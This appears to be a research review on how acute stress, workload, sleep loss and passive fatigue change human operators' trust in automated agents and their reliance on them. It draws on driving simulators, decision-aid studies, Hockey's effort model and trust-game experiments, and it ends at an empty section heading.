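# How Stress and Fatigue Change Operators' Trust in Automated Agents and Their Reliance on Them

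## What trust, reliance, stress and fatigue mean here

An automated agent is a system that advises on or carries out a task that a person would otherwise do. Examples include autopilots, programs that mark suspicious areas on a scan, and AI models that edit files and run commands. The operator is the person who uses, supervises or can override the agent. Much of this work happens at night, late in long shifts or during emergencies, and psychologists and engineers have studied how those conditions affect the way operators work with agents.

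A common summary of the findings is that stress lowers trust and makes people averse to risk, while fatigue makes people over-rely on automation without performing any better. The two claims come from separate bodies of research. Evidence for the claim about stress comes mostly from economic games between people, above all the trust game, in which a player decides whether to hand money to a stranger who may keep it. Evidence for the claim about fatigue comes from people working with machines, often in driving simulators. In a 2012 experiment, *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, drivers who were already fatigued at the start were more likely to choose automation, but using it did not relieve their fatigue.

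Research on trust between people and research on trust in automation may not be about the same thing. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) reviewed both in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* and concluded that intentions matter most when people trust each other, while competence matters most when they trust automation. A stressed player may fear that a stranger will cheat, whereas an operator mostly worries that the machine will be wrong. The driving result has a separate limitation, because turning automation on counts as using it, but that use is excessive only if the automation was wrong or needed watching.

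### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Both conditions are necessary, so an operator who can see at a glance that an answer is correct does not need to trust the agent that gave it.

Research on trust between people more often uses the definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor that party. This places trust closer to action than Lee and See do. They separate trust from action with a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about the agent shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude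 in this sequence, and reliance is the final behaviour, such as switching the agent on, accepting its advice or leaving it unchecked.

Whether operators rely on automation depends on more than their trust in it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. Stress and fatigue could change all of these factors, so a tired operator might rely more on a machine without trusting it more.

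Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured trust and reliance separately. Their online participants judged whether an image held more blue or more orange squares, saw an aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Every ten trials, they used a slider to rate their agreement that they could trust the aid. Holland and colleagues measured reliance as how often participants switched to the aid's answer when their first answer differed from it. Over six blocks, the aid became steadily more reliable for one group and less reliable for the other. Switching weakly followed these changes in reliability, while trust ratings stayed flat. Trust questionnaires and measures of reliance are therefore poor evidence about each other.

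Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds an agent's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In their example of distrust, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

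### When reliance becomes over-reliance

Over-reliance means relying on the agent when it is wrong, or when the operator should have checked. Under-reliance means rejecting or switching off an agent that would have been right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies of AI advice that measured such errors objectively. It excluded several others because they recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind.

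Two more terms describe how over-reliance happens. Complacency is checking an agent less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. An operator can be complacent for months without harm if the agent makes no mistakes in that time. Automation bias is using the agent's output in place of one's own search for evidence. It leads operators to follow wrong advice and to miss problems because the agent didn't flag them.

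Experimenters can observe people accepting wrong advice only in cases where they know the advice is wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves. Verification means looking at independent evidence before accepting the output, and experimenters can study it by logging which images, readings or sources the operator opened. To judge complacency from the share opened, they must first decide how much checking the task called for. Time before accepting is the easiest measure to collect but the hardest to interpret, because a quick acceptance may reflect blind faith or an easy case, and a slow one careful checking or drowsiness. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, people took longer to go against an AI partner than to go along with it.

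An invented example shows why the counting matters. An aid answers yes or no in 100 cases and is right in 90. A rested operator accepts 88 of the right recommendations and 3 of the wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, she gets the correct one whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation, so she has 88 + 7 = 95 correct outcomes. After a night without sleep, she accepts all 90 right recommendations and 8 of the wrong ones, so she has 90 + 2 = 92 correct outcomes.

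| Invented example | Rested | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted, of 100 | 91 | 98 |
| Right recommendations accepted, of 90 | 88 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Correct outcomes, of 100 | 95 | 92 |

She now accepts only seven more recommendations and gets three fewer cases right, but she follows 80% of the wrong advice, up from 30%. Someone who accepted everything unread would get 90 cases right, so her supervision used to add five correct outcomes and now adds two. An experiment with few wrong recommendations could easily miss this change. The totals also count all mistakes equally, though mistakes in a hospital or a cockpit are seldom equally serious.

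A second invented operator dislikes the same aid. Rested, he accepts 70 right recommendations and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones, for 78 correct outcomes, well below what the aid would achieve alone. Late in his shift, he accepts 86 right recommendations and rejects 6 wrong ones, for 92 correct outcomes. His acceptances rise from 72 to 90, more steeply than hers, and he does much better even though he follows twice as many wrong recommendations. Someone who looked only at acceptance rates would conclude that tiredness had harmed both operators.

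Acceptance has another weakness: an operator who agrees with the aid may simply have reached the same answer unaided. Many experimenters therefore collect an answer before showing the advice and another afterwards. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) confines its measures of appropriate reliance to cases of initial disagreement and works out two fractions:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where the person started wrong and the AI was right.
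- Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person stood firm, out of those where the person started right and the AI was wrong.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same two measures. Suppose that, without the aid, the first operator would be wrong in 15 of the 90 cases where the aid is right, and right in 8 of the 10 where it is wrong. When rested, she switches to the aid's answer in 13 of the 15 and keeps her own answer in 7 of the 8, scoring 0.87 and 0.88. When tired, she switches in all 15 but keeps her own answer in only 2 of the 8, scoring 1.00 and 0.25. In both conditions, two of the wrong recommendations she accepts are mistakes she would have made without the aid.

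That calculation assumes that her unaided answers are as good after a night without sleep as before. If they are worse, switching more often may be sensible, and a researcher needs her unaided score in both conditions to know whether it is. Holland and colleagues also suspect that answering first changes how people see the advice that follows, so the procedure may affect what it measures.

What the operator accepted is harder to determine when an AI model writes text or code. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a user may keep one claim from an answer, drop another and adopt the answer's overall framing over several turns. The measures they suggest include planting errors and tracking whether users follow links to sources. Heavy use with little checking may be a warning sign even when the usual scores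 look fine.

### Acute stress, workload and chronic stress

In *Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Measures to Estimate Human States and Decisions*, Neubauer, Schaefer and colleagues (2020) treat stress, workload, fatigue, vigilance and trust as separate states that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from questionnaires, performance and bodily signals. They note that different measures of a person's state do not always correlate well.

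Acute stress is a short-lived physical and mental response to a threat or demand. Adrenaline acts within seconds and raises the heart rate, while the hormone cortisol rises over tens of minutes. An operator who decides two minutes after an alarm is therefore in a different physical state from one who decides half an hour later, even if both say they feel stressed.

The best-known way to produce acute stress in a laboratory is the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview that Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch (2015), in *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm*, describe as a source of social threat. In *Empathy Modulates the Effect of Stress Reactivity on Generous Giving*, participants waited ten minutes in anticipation, then gave a five-minute speech and did mental arithmetic for five minutes. Two evaluators in lab coats watched without reacting, and the experimenters said they would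 film the performance. A control group followed the same timetable with no audience. Researchers usually check that such a procedure has worked by measuring cortisol in saliva, recording heart rate and asking people how they feel. What people report can differ from what the bodily measures show. In *Acute social and physical stress interact to influence social behavior*, social anxiety changed how stressed people felt but not their bodily response.

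Being judged by strangers is also a particular kind of stress. An operator facing a cascade of alarms may feel no social threat but have a lot to do and little time to do it. Workload is the attention and effort a task demands, and a person can have a heavy workload and still be calm. Workload can affect trust by itself. *Effects of Cognitive Load on Trusting Behavior* (Samson and Kostyszyn, 2015) found less trust in the trust game when players had to memorise characters or listen to a disturbing noise. An experimenter who stresses people by giving them a harder task therefore cannot tell whether stress or workload changed their choices. Time pressure can have a more direct effect, by leaving operators no time to check the agent or switch it on.

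Chronic stress builds up over months or years. Studies of it compare people with different histories, so they cannot show how an emergency affects someone over the next ten minutes. Nitschke, Mikus and colleagues (2026), in *Lifetime stressor exposure is associated with altered trust formation and social learning*, link greater lifetime stress to lower initial trust, but also to better judgment of which partners deserve trust. Hair cortisol, which *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* compares with choices in a trust game, reflects exposure over weeks or months, so it cannot replace a saliva sample taken after a stressful event.

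### Sleep loss, time on task and monotony

"Fatigue" is a less precise word than "stress". Saxby, Matthews and colleagues (2013) observe in *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* that people use it both for causes, such as lost sleep or prolonged work, and for the state those causes produce. An experimenter who keeps someone awake all night still has to check whether the lost sleep produced that state.

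Sleep loss means fatigue from being awake for a long time or sleeping too little. The need for sleep grows with hours awake, and the body clock also raises or lowers alertness. *The Effect of Partial Sleep Deprivation and Time-on-Task* reports that the pressure to fall asleep is strongest between four and six in the morning, with another low point in alertness between one and four in the afternoon. Researchers induce sleep loss by keeping people awake overnight or cutting their sleep to a few hours. They often check its effects with the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). They also often use the psychomotor vigilance test, in which people press a button whenever a signal appears at unpredictable intervals, and responses slower than half a second count as lapses.

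A person who slept well can still tire from the work itself, which is usually called time-on-task fatigue. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) divides this into active and passive fatigue, and separates both from sleepiness. Active fatigue follows long stretches of continual adjustment, such as steering through heavy traffic. Passive fatigue follows long stretches of watching with little or nothing to do, so supervising a reliable machine is likely to cause it.

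Saxby and colleagues induced active and passive fatigue in a driving simulator, in drives of 10, 30 or 50 minutes. To induce active fatigue, they programmed gusts of wind that forced drivers to keep correcting. To induce passive fatigue, they fully automated speed and steering and told drivers to watch two red diamonds on the display, one of which would turn into an arrow if the automation failed, though it never did. A control group drove normally. Afterwards the drivers rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a six-part questionnaire, and completed another questionnaire on engagement, distress and worry. The wind left drivers distressed and overloaded, while the automation left them disengaged. Anyone making a claim about how fatigue affects reliance therefore has to specify which kind of fatigue they mean.

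Questionnaires interrupt a monotonous task and may wake people up, so researchers also measure fatigue with reaction times and brain recordings. In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, drivers' performance on a detection task began to decline after about 40 minutes of automated driving. A colleague might not notice passive fatigue, because it can dull attention without yawning or the other usual signs of sleepiness, according to *Understanding mental fatigue and its detection*.

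Outside the laboratory, these states usually occur together. A nurse at five in the morning may be short of sleep, ten hours into a shift and bored by a quiet monitor. An alarm can then add acute stress and a heavy workload within a minute.

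## What theories of effort and confidence predict

Someone who is short of sleep and suddenly busy can work harder or look for an easier way to do the job, such as accepting an automated agent's output without checking it. Bob Hockey's compensatory control model, published in 1997, is an influential theory of how people make that choice. It covers performance under stress and fatigue in general, so what it predicts about automated agents has to be inferred.

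### Protecting the main goal

*Hybrid framework of fatigue* (Borghetti, Curley and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as two control loops. In the lower loop, people carry out well-learned skills with little effort and no distress. An "effort monitor" compares their performance with their own standard for the task. If performance falls short, control can pass to the upper loop, where they can either put in more effort, which protects performance but causes strain, or lower the standard, which is more comfortable but means doing the task less well.

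People also limit how much effort they are willing to put in. Earle, Hockey and colleagues call this limit an effort budget in *Separating the effects of task load and task motivation*. Effort rises with the demands of the task until it reaches the limit. People may then raise the limit if the goal still matters to them, or keep it the same or lower it if the goal has lost value or they feel increasingly tired. In this theory, fatigue is a signal that pushes people to give up unrewarding activities.

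People protect the goal they care about most, so the first losses appear in other areas. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* describes these losses as latent decrements, such as neglected side tasks, reliance on cruder rules of thumb, worse moods and poorer teamwork.

How fatigue changes an operator's reliance on a decision aid may depend on her main goal. For example, a hospital pharmacist might spend the night approving doses recommended by an aid while also answering the telephone and keeping a log. If her main goal is to let no wrong dose through, checking patients' charts serves that goal. When she is tired, she may check more charts than she would by day because she doubts her own alertness, and she will take longer to answer the telephone. If her main goal is to clear the queue by six, checking charts slows her down, so she will approve doses after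 a glance.

Under this model, operators may therefore verify either more or less. This depends partly on what the operator regards as the main goal, which instructions and supervisors can influence. It also depends on how much effort a check takes. Opening a chart, for example, takes less than ringing a ward. Feedback matters too, because the effort monitor responds to shortfalls that the operator notices. If an aid has been right for months, results stay good however little she checks it, so nothing prompts her to try harder.

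An experiment by Earle and colleagues suggests that time may matter as well. Their 28 participants ran a simulated life-support system in three 100-minute sessions, taking over by hand when one, three or five automatic controllers failed. Some participants received standard instructions. The others were told that delicate experiments on board depended on stable conditions, and that they should make every effort to maintain them. This appeal increased the effort participants reported, but not how demanding or worrying they found the task. Their fatigue still rose more steeply with the number of failures than in the other group.

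Participants then searched for faults in networks of 30 connected points. Those who had heard the appeal used low-effort strategies more, although each wrong choice caused a three-second delay. An operator who checks everything carefully for most of the night may therefore start taking shortcuts towards the end, and a short experiment would cover only the careful phase. However, the participants had no decision aid, and during the sessions the experimenters relied on participants' own ratings of effort and fatigue.

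The model's prediction for a stressed operator depends mostly on how much time is available. An emergency immediately raises the demands on the operator, and the high stakes are a reason to make more effort. That extra effort can go into checking the agent's answer if there are minutes to spare, but with only seconds, even a highly motivated operator may have to accept the answer or ignore it.

A theory that allows both outcomes is hard to refute. To test it, researchers have to establish the operator's priorities beforehand and measure effort and performance on side tasks as well as accuracy. If exhausted operators checked the agent more without reporting more effort or neglecting anything else, that would count against the theory.

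### Trust compared with self-confidence

Hockey's model does not include trust. Lee and Moray (1994) proposed that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust their own ability to do the task, and otherwise work by hand. This rule grew out of research with a simulated juice-pasteurisation plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment from that research in which participants could set two pumps and a heater to automatic or manual control. Trust in a pump rose slightly while it worked and fell sharply when it failed.

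Gao and Lee later turned the rule into a formula, which Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) reproduce in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*:

preference for automation = trust − self-confidence

Suppose a rested operator rates her trust in an agent at 70 out of 100 and her self-confidence at 75. Her preference for the agent, which is her trust minus her self-confidence, is −5, so she works by hand. After a night awake, her trust has fallen 8 points to 62, but her self-confidence has fallen 20 points to 55. Her preference is now +7, so she hands the task to the agent, although she trusts it less than she did the day before.

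Stress could have the opposite effect. If an alarm lowers an operator's trust from 70 to 60 and his self-confidence from 65 to 62, his preference for automation (trust minus self-confidence) drops from +5 to −2, and he takes manual control. The rule therefore gives no fixed prediction for stress or fatigue, because the outcome depends on which rating falls further and whether the difference between them crosses zero.

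The change need not be immediate. In Gao and Lee's model, both ratings move only part of the way towards the operator's current beliefs at each step. Leaving out random variation, the formula for trust is:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × believed capability of the agent

The formula for self-confidence is the same, but uses the operator's belief about her own capability instead of the agent's. The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the ratings change. Suppose s is 0.2 and, after her night awake, the first operator believes the agent's capability is 58 and her own is 45.

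| Invented example | Trust | Self-confidence | Preference | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 70.0 | 75.0 | −5.0 | By hand |
| After one update | 67.6 | 69.0 | −1.4 | By hand |
| After two updates | 65.7 | 64.2 | +1.5 | Agent |
| After five updates | 61.9 | 54.8 | +7.1 | Agent |

The calculation depends on her noticing her own decline. If she still rates her capability at 75, she will keep working by hand, however badly she is doing.

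Trust and self-confidence may also affect each other. Yang and colleagues asked 75 people to memorise pictures and then identify the one they had seen in each of 40 pairs. For each pair, participants chose a picture, saw an aid's recommendation, chose again and learned whether their final answer was correct. Their trust in the aid rose more after a correct recommendation if their own first choice had been wrong. If sleep loss causes more mistakes, a good aid will have more chances to correct them, so an operator's trust could rise while her self-confidence falls. Both changes would make her more likely to rely on the aid.

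Recent experiments raise doubts about the rule. In the coloured-squares experiment by Holland and colleagues, switching followed the aid's reliability although trust and self-confidence both stayed flat, with self-confidence at about 80 out of 100. If the rule were complete, switching should not have changed. However, neither group's trend in switching was statistically significant on its own. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants had too little feedback to judge their own performance.

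They had built on an experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust fell even among people whose aid was improving. Their performance rose, so they were probably still using the aid's advice, although Rittenberg's team did not measure that directly. Participants with more self-confidence also adjusted their trust more as the aid's reliability changed. Self-confidence may therefore help people notice how good an agent is, as well as making them less inclined to use it. If so, a tired operator who has lost self-confidence might also be slower to notice that the agent is getting worse.

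The subtraction also treats a point of trust as equal to a point of self-confidence, though people may use the two scales differently. In addition, the rule covers only who does the task, not how much the operator checks the results. An operator can hand a task to the agent and still check every result.

### Why watching wears people out

Resource theories and disengagement theories both predict that operators will check less as a long watch goes on, but they differ on whether automation helps. In resource theories, sustained attention draws on a limited supply that people cannot replenish before the task ends. Automation should slow this depletion if it takes over demanding work, but not if it leaves the operator with hours of close monitoring, which also requires attention.

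Borghetti and colleagues relay a common criticism that resource theorists have not specified what the resource is or how it is depleted. Without a separate measure of the resource, these theorists can explain any decline in performance as depletion. *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* reports that researchers still debate whether fatigue reduces mental resources at all.

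According to the disengagement account of passive fatigue, operators can still pay attention but stop doing so because the task gives them so little to do. This fits Saxby and colleagues' finding that drivers became disengaged when automation took over both speed and steering. If the account is correct, automating more of the task makes this kind of fatigue worse.

Giving a bored operator a small extra task could help tell the accounts apart. The task should worsen her monitoring if her attention is running out, but improve it if she has disengaged, provided the task is not demanding enough to distract her. Disengagement more easily explains the finding that automation did not relieve drivers who were already tired, but the resource account could also explain it if watching the automation also used up attention.

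If fatigue comes from the effort people put in, as Hockey's model proposes, automation reduces fatigue only for operators who use it to work less hard. An operator who checks every output may end a night shift as tired as one who did the work by hand.

Fatigue may also cause brief lapses in attention rather than a steady decline. Borghetti and colleagues describe a computer model of fatigue by Veksler and Gunzelmann, in which gaps of tens of milliseconds, called microlapses, become more frequent as a task goes on. In the reaction-time data they modelled, responses slower than half a second rose from 1% early in the task to over 5% by the end. The same mechanism gave a good fit to data from people who had gone 24 hours without sleep. A sleepy operator could therefore miss what one of her sources shows, even if a log confirms that she opened every source she needed.

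Borghetti and colleagues combined this model with Hockey's by treating microlapses as brief escapes from effort. They used fast brain waves as a sign of motivation, and their combined models fitted the data at least as well as one based on microlapses alone. But the brain signal did not track the slowing of responses over time, so the link between motivation and lapses remains uncertain.

### Stress, attention and habit

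People under stress concentrate on what seems central and lose track of the rest, which psychologists call attentional tunnelling. How this affects their reliance on an agent depends on what they are concentrating on. If the agent's recommendation fills the alarm screen and the evidence is on another page, a stressed operator will probably check the evidence less. A stressed pilot who is absorbed in flying by hand may miss the agent's advice altogether.

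Worry can have a similar effect. DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) describe distraction theories, in which worrying under pressure acts as a second task that takes attention from the work. Cross-checking requires an operator to hold the agent's answer in mind while comparing it with other evidence, so worry should impair cross-checking more than it impairs pressing "accept".

Stress may also shift people from deliberate choices to habitual ones, though the evidence is indirect. The trade magazine Aviation Safety explains that well-practised skills withstand stress better because they demand less working memory. *Modelling perception-action coupling in the phenomenological experience of "hitting the wall"* suggests that in exhausted long-distance runners, reactions to immediate stimuli weaken control by longer-term goals. If operators respond in the same way, stress would make differences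 in training more visible. An operator who habitually clicks "accept" would do so in an emergency, while a pilot drilled in cross-checking would still check.

Mild and severe stress may have different effects. The National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997) presents a model by Hancock and Warm in which people adapt to stress within a range, and their performance fails progressively beyond it. The stress of a mock interview could fall within that range, while that of a real emergency could exceed it.

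Neither narrowed attention nor habit implies that a stressed operator has a lower opinion of the agent. In the table, "none" means the theory makes no direct prediction.

| Theory | Trust | Use of the agent | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory control, if checking is part of the main goal | None | Depends on whether it protects that goal | More, while side tasks suffer; may fall later |
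| Compensatory control, if checking is secondary | None | More, as a way to save effort | Less |
| Trust compared with self-confidence | May fall or rise | More if self-confidence falls further than trust; less if trust falls further | None |
| Limited attention resources | None | More, if the agent takes over demanding work | Less as the watch goes on |
| Disengagement | None | None; automation deepens the fatigue | Less, until the operator has something to do |
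| Narrowed attention under stress | None | More if the agent's advice is central; less if it is peripheral | Less, if the evidence is peripheral |
| Habit under stress | None | Whatever the operator usually does | Whatever the operator usually does |

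## Experiments on stress, risk and trust between people

The claims that stress lowers trust and makes people averse to risk rest on experiments with trust games and gambles. Some support the claims and others contradict them. Reviews that pool the results do not support either claim as a general rule.

### How the trust game works

In the trust game, one player, the investor, decides how much money to send to an anonymous partner, the trustee, who then decides how much to send back. In *The neural circuitry of affect-induced distortions of trust*, Engelmann, Meyer and colleagues (2019) gave the investor 24 Swiss francs in each round and tripled whatever the investor sent before passing it to the trustee.

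If the investor sends 16 francs and keeps 8, the trustee receives 48 francs. If he returns half, she ends the round with 8 + 24 = 32 francs and he keeps 24. If he returns nothing, she has only 8 francs, when she could have kept 24 for certain.

Because the money triples on the way, the investor recovers what she sent only if the trustee returns at least a third of what he receives. Suppose she thinks that he will either return half or keep everything, and that the probability of his returning half is p. Her average gain from sending x francs is then:

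average gain = 1.5 × p × x − x

This is positive if p is more than two thirds. At p = 0.7, sending 16 francs leaves her with 24.8 francs on average, slightly more than if she sent nothing. If stress lowers p to 0.6, the average drops to 22.4 francs and she does better by keeping her money.

A stressed investor might also keep her money without thinking any worse of the trustee. Stress may have made her unwilling to risk 16 francs for an average gain of 0.8 francs. Or she may mind being cheated more than losing the same sum through bad luck, and stress may increase her dislike of being cheated. The experimenter sees only a smaller transfer in each case, so some teams add a gamble with matching payoffs and no human partner. If stress reduces transfers to a person but not bets on the gamble, a general dislike of risk cannot explain the reduction.

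Other teams use a simpler version in which the first player chooses only whether to trust. Von Dawans, Ditzen and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of acute stress on social behavior in women*, gave each woman four such choices with different payoffs, so her trust score could range from 0 to 4. To measure trustworthiness, they also had her play four rounds as the second player, deciding in advance whether to pay her partner back if the partner trusted her. In a sharing game, she could give money to a partner who had no say in the outcome. In a punishment game, she could reject an unfair split, which left both players with nothing.

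Only the first player's choice shows trust, though researchers often group trust, trustworthiness and sharing as prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that benefits others. A second player who pays partners back more often under stress has become fairer or more generous, but isn't relying on anyone. An operator who relies on an automated agent is in the first player's position.

### How experimenters put people under stress

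Many of these experimenters use a group version of the Trier Social Stress Test, which puts several people through the mock interview at once. Von Dawans and colleagues invited women in groups of six, always in the early evening because cortisol levels change over the day. The women gave a first saliva sample, read the rules of the games and answered questions to show they understood the rules. They then had five minutes to prepare for the test. On the way to the test room they walked past their future partners, so they would believe the partners were real.

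| Minutes from the start | Stressed group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Speak in public, one after another | Read quietly, all at the same time |
| 12–17 | Make the first 12 decisions about money | The same |
| 17–25 | Do mental arithmetic | Do easy counting |
| 25–30 | Make the last 12 decisions | The same |

The researchers took eight saliva samples over the session and recorded heart rate. Cortisol rose in the stressed women and fell in the control group. The partners did not take the test, because people may treat fellow sufferers differently from other strangers.

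The judges follow a script too. *Tend-and-befriend toward peers, fight-or-flight toward stressors* (Oswald, Dvorak and colleagues, 2026) used specially trained judges. A man always led the session and a woman always sat beside him in silence, so that every group faced much the same jury.

Other methods stress the body more than the mind. In the cold pressor test, participants hold a hand in cold water for up to three minutes. Parslow and Rose (2022) explain in *Stress and risk* that this raises heart rate and blood pressure but does not trigger the cortisol response unless the experimenter also watches and films the participant. Two stress experiments may therefore put people in quite different bodily states.

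Engelmann and colleagues used the threat of electric shocks. In some blocks, participants expected somewhat painful shocks at unpredictable moments, and in others only weak ones that they could just feel. An experimenter can turn this threat on and off many times in a session and compare the same person's decisions under both conditions. Engelmann's team describes the resulting state as "aversive affect", an unpleasant emotion unrelated to the choice at hand, and contrasts it with ordinary stress procedures such as a mock interview. The interview works only once per session, and people are already recovering from it when they make their later decisions.

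### Does stress make people avoid risk?

By contrast, Starcke and Brand concluded in a 2016 meta-analysis that stressed people tend to take more risks and to favour immediate rewards. They suspected that the effect depends on the delay between the stress and the decision, and on people's sex and age. But as Parslow and Rose note, they found no statistically significant evidence that any of these factors mattered.

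Parslow and Rose list 16 earlier experiments with methods similar to their own. Sorted by outcome, they show how little agreement there is.

| Effect of stress on risk-taking | Experiments |
|---|---|
| No significant effect | 5 |
| More risk-taking, often only in some people or conditions | 5 |
| Less risk-taking, only in some people or conditions | 3 |
| More in some people or conditions, less in others | 3 |

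Many of the effects appear only in a subgroup, such as people whose cortisol rose or people with high social anxiety, and a researcher who tests enough subgroups will find some effects by chance. The conditions that seem to matter also differ between experiments. In one with 40 people, participants took fewer risks 5 and 18 minutes after the stress and more risks after 28 minutes. In another, with 352 people, participants took more risks only directly after the stress, so no simple rule about timing fits both experiments.

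Experiments also give inconsistent results on how stress affects choices about gains and losses. People commonly play safe when they stand to gain and gamble when they stand to lose, and a 2009 experiment by Porcelli and Delgado found that stress strengthened this tendency. That would matter in an emergency, where every option may look like a loss. But in one experiment on Parslow and Rose's list, stressed people became more cautious about gains and did not change their choices about losses. In another, they became more cautious about losses and did not change their choices about gains. *Stress and Decision Making*, a later review by Porcelli and Delgado (2017), describes the influence of stress on decisions as too complex for simple predictions based on fight-or-flight, the idea that stress prepares people to attack or escape.

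Part of the disagreement may come from participants' mistakes. Parslow and Rose's 194 participants chose between two coin tosses on each line of a list. The safer toss was the same on every line, while one prize in the riskier toss grew down the list. A consistent person starts with the safer toss, switches to the riskier one when the prize is large enough, and never switches back. Many researchers measure caution by counting the safe choices.

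An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a calm participant sees a list of ten lines and prefers the safer toss on the first three and the riskier toss on the other seven, so she makes three safe choices. Under stress, her preferences stay the same, but she mistakenly picks the other option on 20% of lines. She now makes an average of 2.4 safe choices on the first three lines and 1.4 on the other seven. Her average total rises from 3 to 3.8, which makes her look more cautious when she is only making more mistakes. If she had preferred the safer toss on seven lines, the same error rate would lower her average from 7 to 6.2 and make her look bolder. Only 2 of the 16 earlier experiments took any account of such mistakes.

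Parslow and Rose tested directly whether stress changes people's preference for risk once mistakes are accounted for. They registered their hypotheses in advance and expected stress to increase risk-taking. About 35 minutes after the start of the group Trier test, they found no significant difference between stressed and unstressed people, and a further analysis favoured no change. Stressed women seemed slightly more cautious in an exploratory analysis, but a test of that difference was inconclusive.

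Their sample was larger than most, and the experiment had a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, a Cohen's d of 0.47. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. The experiment could easily have missed a small effect of half that size.

Days of raised cortisol may affect people differently from half an hour of stress. Kandasamy and colleagues (2014) gave volunteers hydrocortisone for eight days, raising their cortisol by about as much as it had risen in financial traders when markets became volatile. The volunteers became more averse to risk, which is probably the clearest support for the idea that stress makes people cautious. But the treatment is a poor model of a sudden alarm. It raises one hormone without causing the fast adrenaline response, the worry or the sense of being judged, and is more like a prolonged crisis.

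Laboratory gambles also tend to leave out time pressure. Open Forum's *How does stress affect decision making?* describes experiments in which 42 people took the Trier test. Stress had little or no effect on the quality of their decisions unless the researchers combined it with time pressure. An operator dealing with an alarm usually faces both, so experiments with unhurried choices may understate the effect on her decisions, and they do not show whether she would become more cautious or less.

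### Experiments in which stress lowered trust

Two theories of how stress changes social behaviour lead to different predictions for the trust game. According to the fight-or-flight theory, which Walter Cannon developed in the early twentieth century, stressed people prepare to attack or escape, so they should trust strangers less. In 2000, Shelley Taylor and colleagues proposed the tend-and-befriend theory, which holds that people under threat care for those close to them and seek allies. They first described this as a female response and later extended it to men. Under this theory, stress should increase trust if the partner in the game looks like a possible ally.

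In *To trust, or not to trust?*, Potts, McCuddy and colleagues (2019) assigned 96 people to a control procedure or to one of two stressful procedures, only one of which involved strong social judgment. Some participants then played a version of the trust game after a short delay and others after a long one. Stress reduced trust overall, but some patterns of bodily reaction were associated with more trust.

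If Potts and colleagues divided people evenly between three procedures and two delays, each group had only 16 members. Groups that small can support a comparison of all stressed participants with all unstressed ones, but they provide only weak evidence about which stressor, delay or bodily reaction caused the change.

To test whether risk aversion could explain a fall in trust, FeldmanHall, Raio and colleagues gave people a gambling game and a trust game with matching stakes (*The Effects of Social Context and Acute Stress on Decision Making*, 2015). Unstressed participants put about as much money into the gamble as they entrusted to partners. Stressed participants gambled more but entrusted less, as Scanferla (2023) reports in *The Exposure to a Lifetime of Stress and its Impact on Trust*. Risk aversion cannot explain why people who gambled more also entrusted less, so something about the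 human partner must have mattered.

Engelmann and colleagues got a different result with a closely matched comparison. Their 41 volunteers played the trust game in a brain scanner, with a person as trustee in some rounds and a computer in others. The computer drew its repayments at random from those that real trustees had made, so the two games offered the same chances of profit.

Across the whole experiment, participants sent an average of 15.37 francs to a person and 12.67 to the computer. When they expected painful shocks, they sent 1.10 francs less to the person and 0.93 less to the computer, or about 7% less in each case. The difference between the two drops was far from statistically significant. In each game, around 7 in 10 participants sent less under threat. Further analysis linked the drop to expecting shocks rather than to whether a shock had just occurred.

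People's behavior suggests that the threat made them more cautious in general, with no special distrust of human partners. In the brain recordings, however, the threat suppressed activity in the left temporoparietal junction, a region people use to work out what others are thinking, during decisions about a person but not during decisions about the computer. People may therefore have sent less for different reasons in the two games. Still, this difference in brain activity is weak evidence that stress harms trust in particular, because the amounts people sent fell by almost the same proportion in both games.

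Oswald and colleagues cite an experiment by Steinbeis and colleagues (2015) as evidence that stress can lead people to avoid or attack others. Scanferla, however, reports that participants in that experiment who started with more cortisol trusted more. Steinbeis's team took the higher initial cortisol as a sign of long-term stress, so this finding concerns chronic stress rather than stress in an emergency.

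### Experiments in which stress made people more trusting or generous

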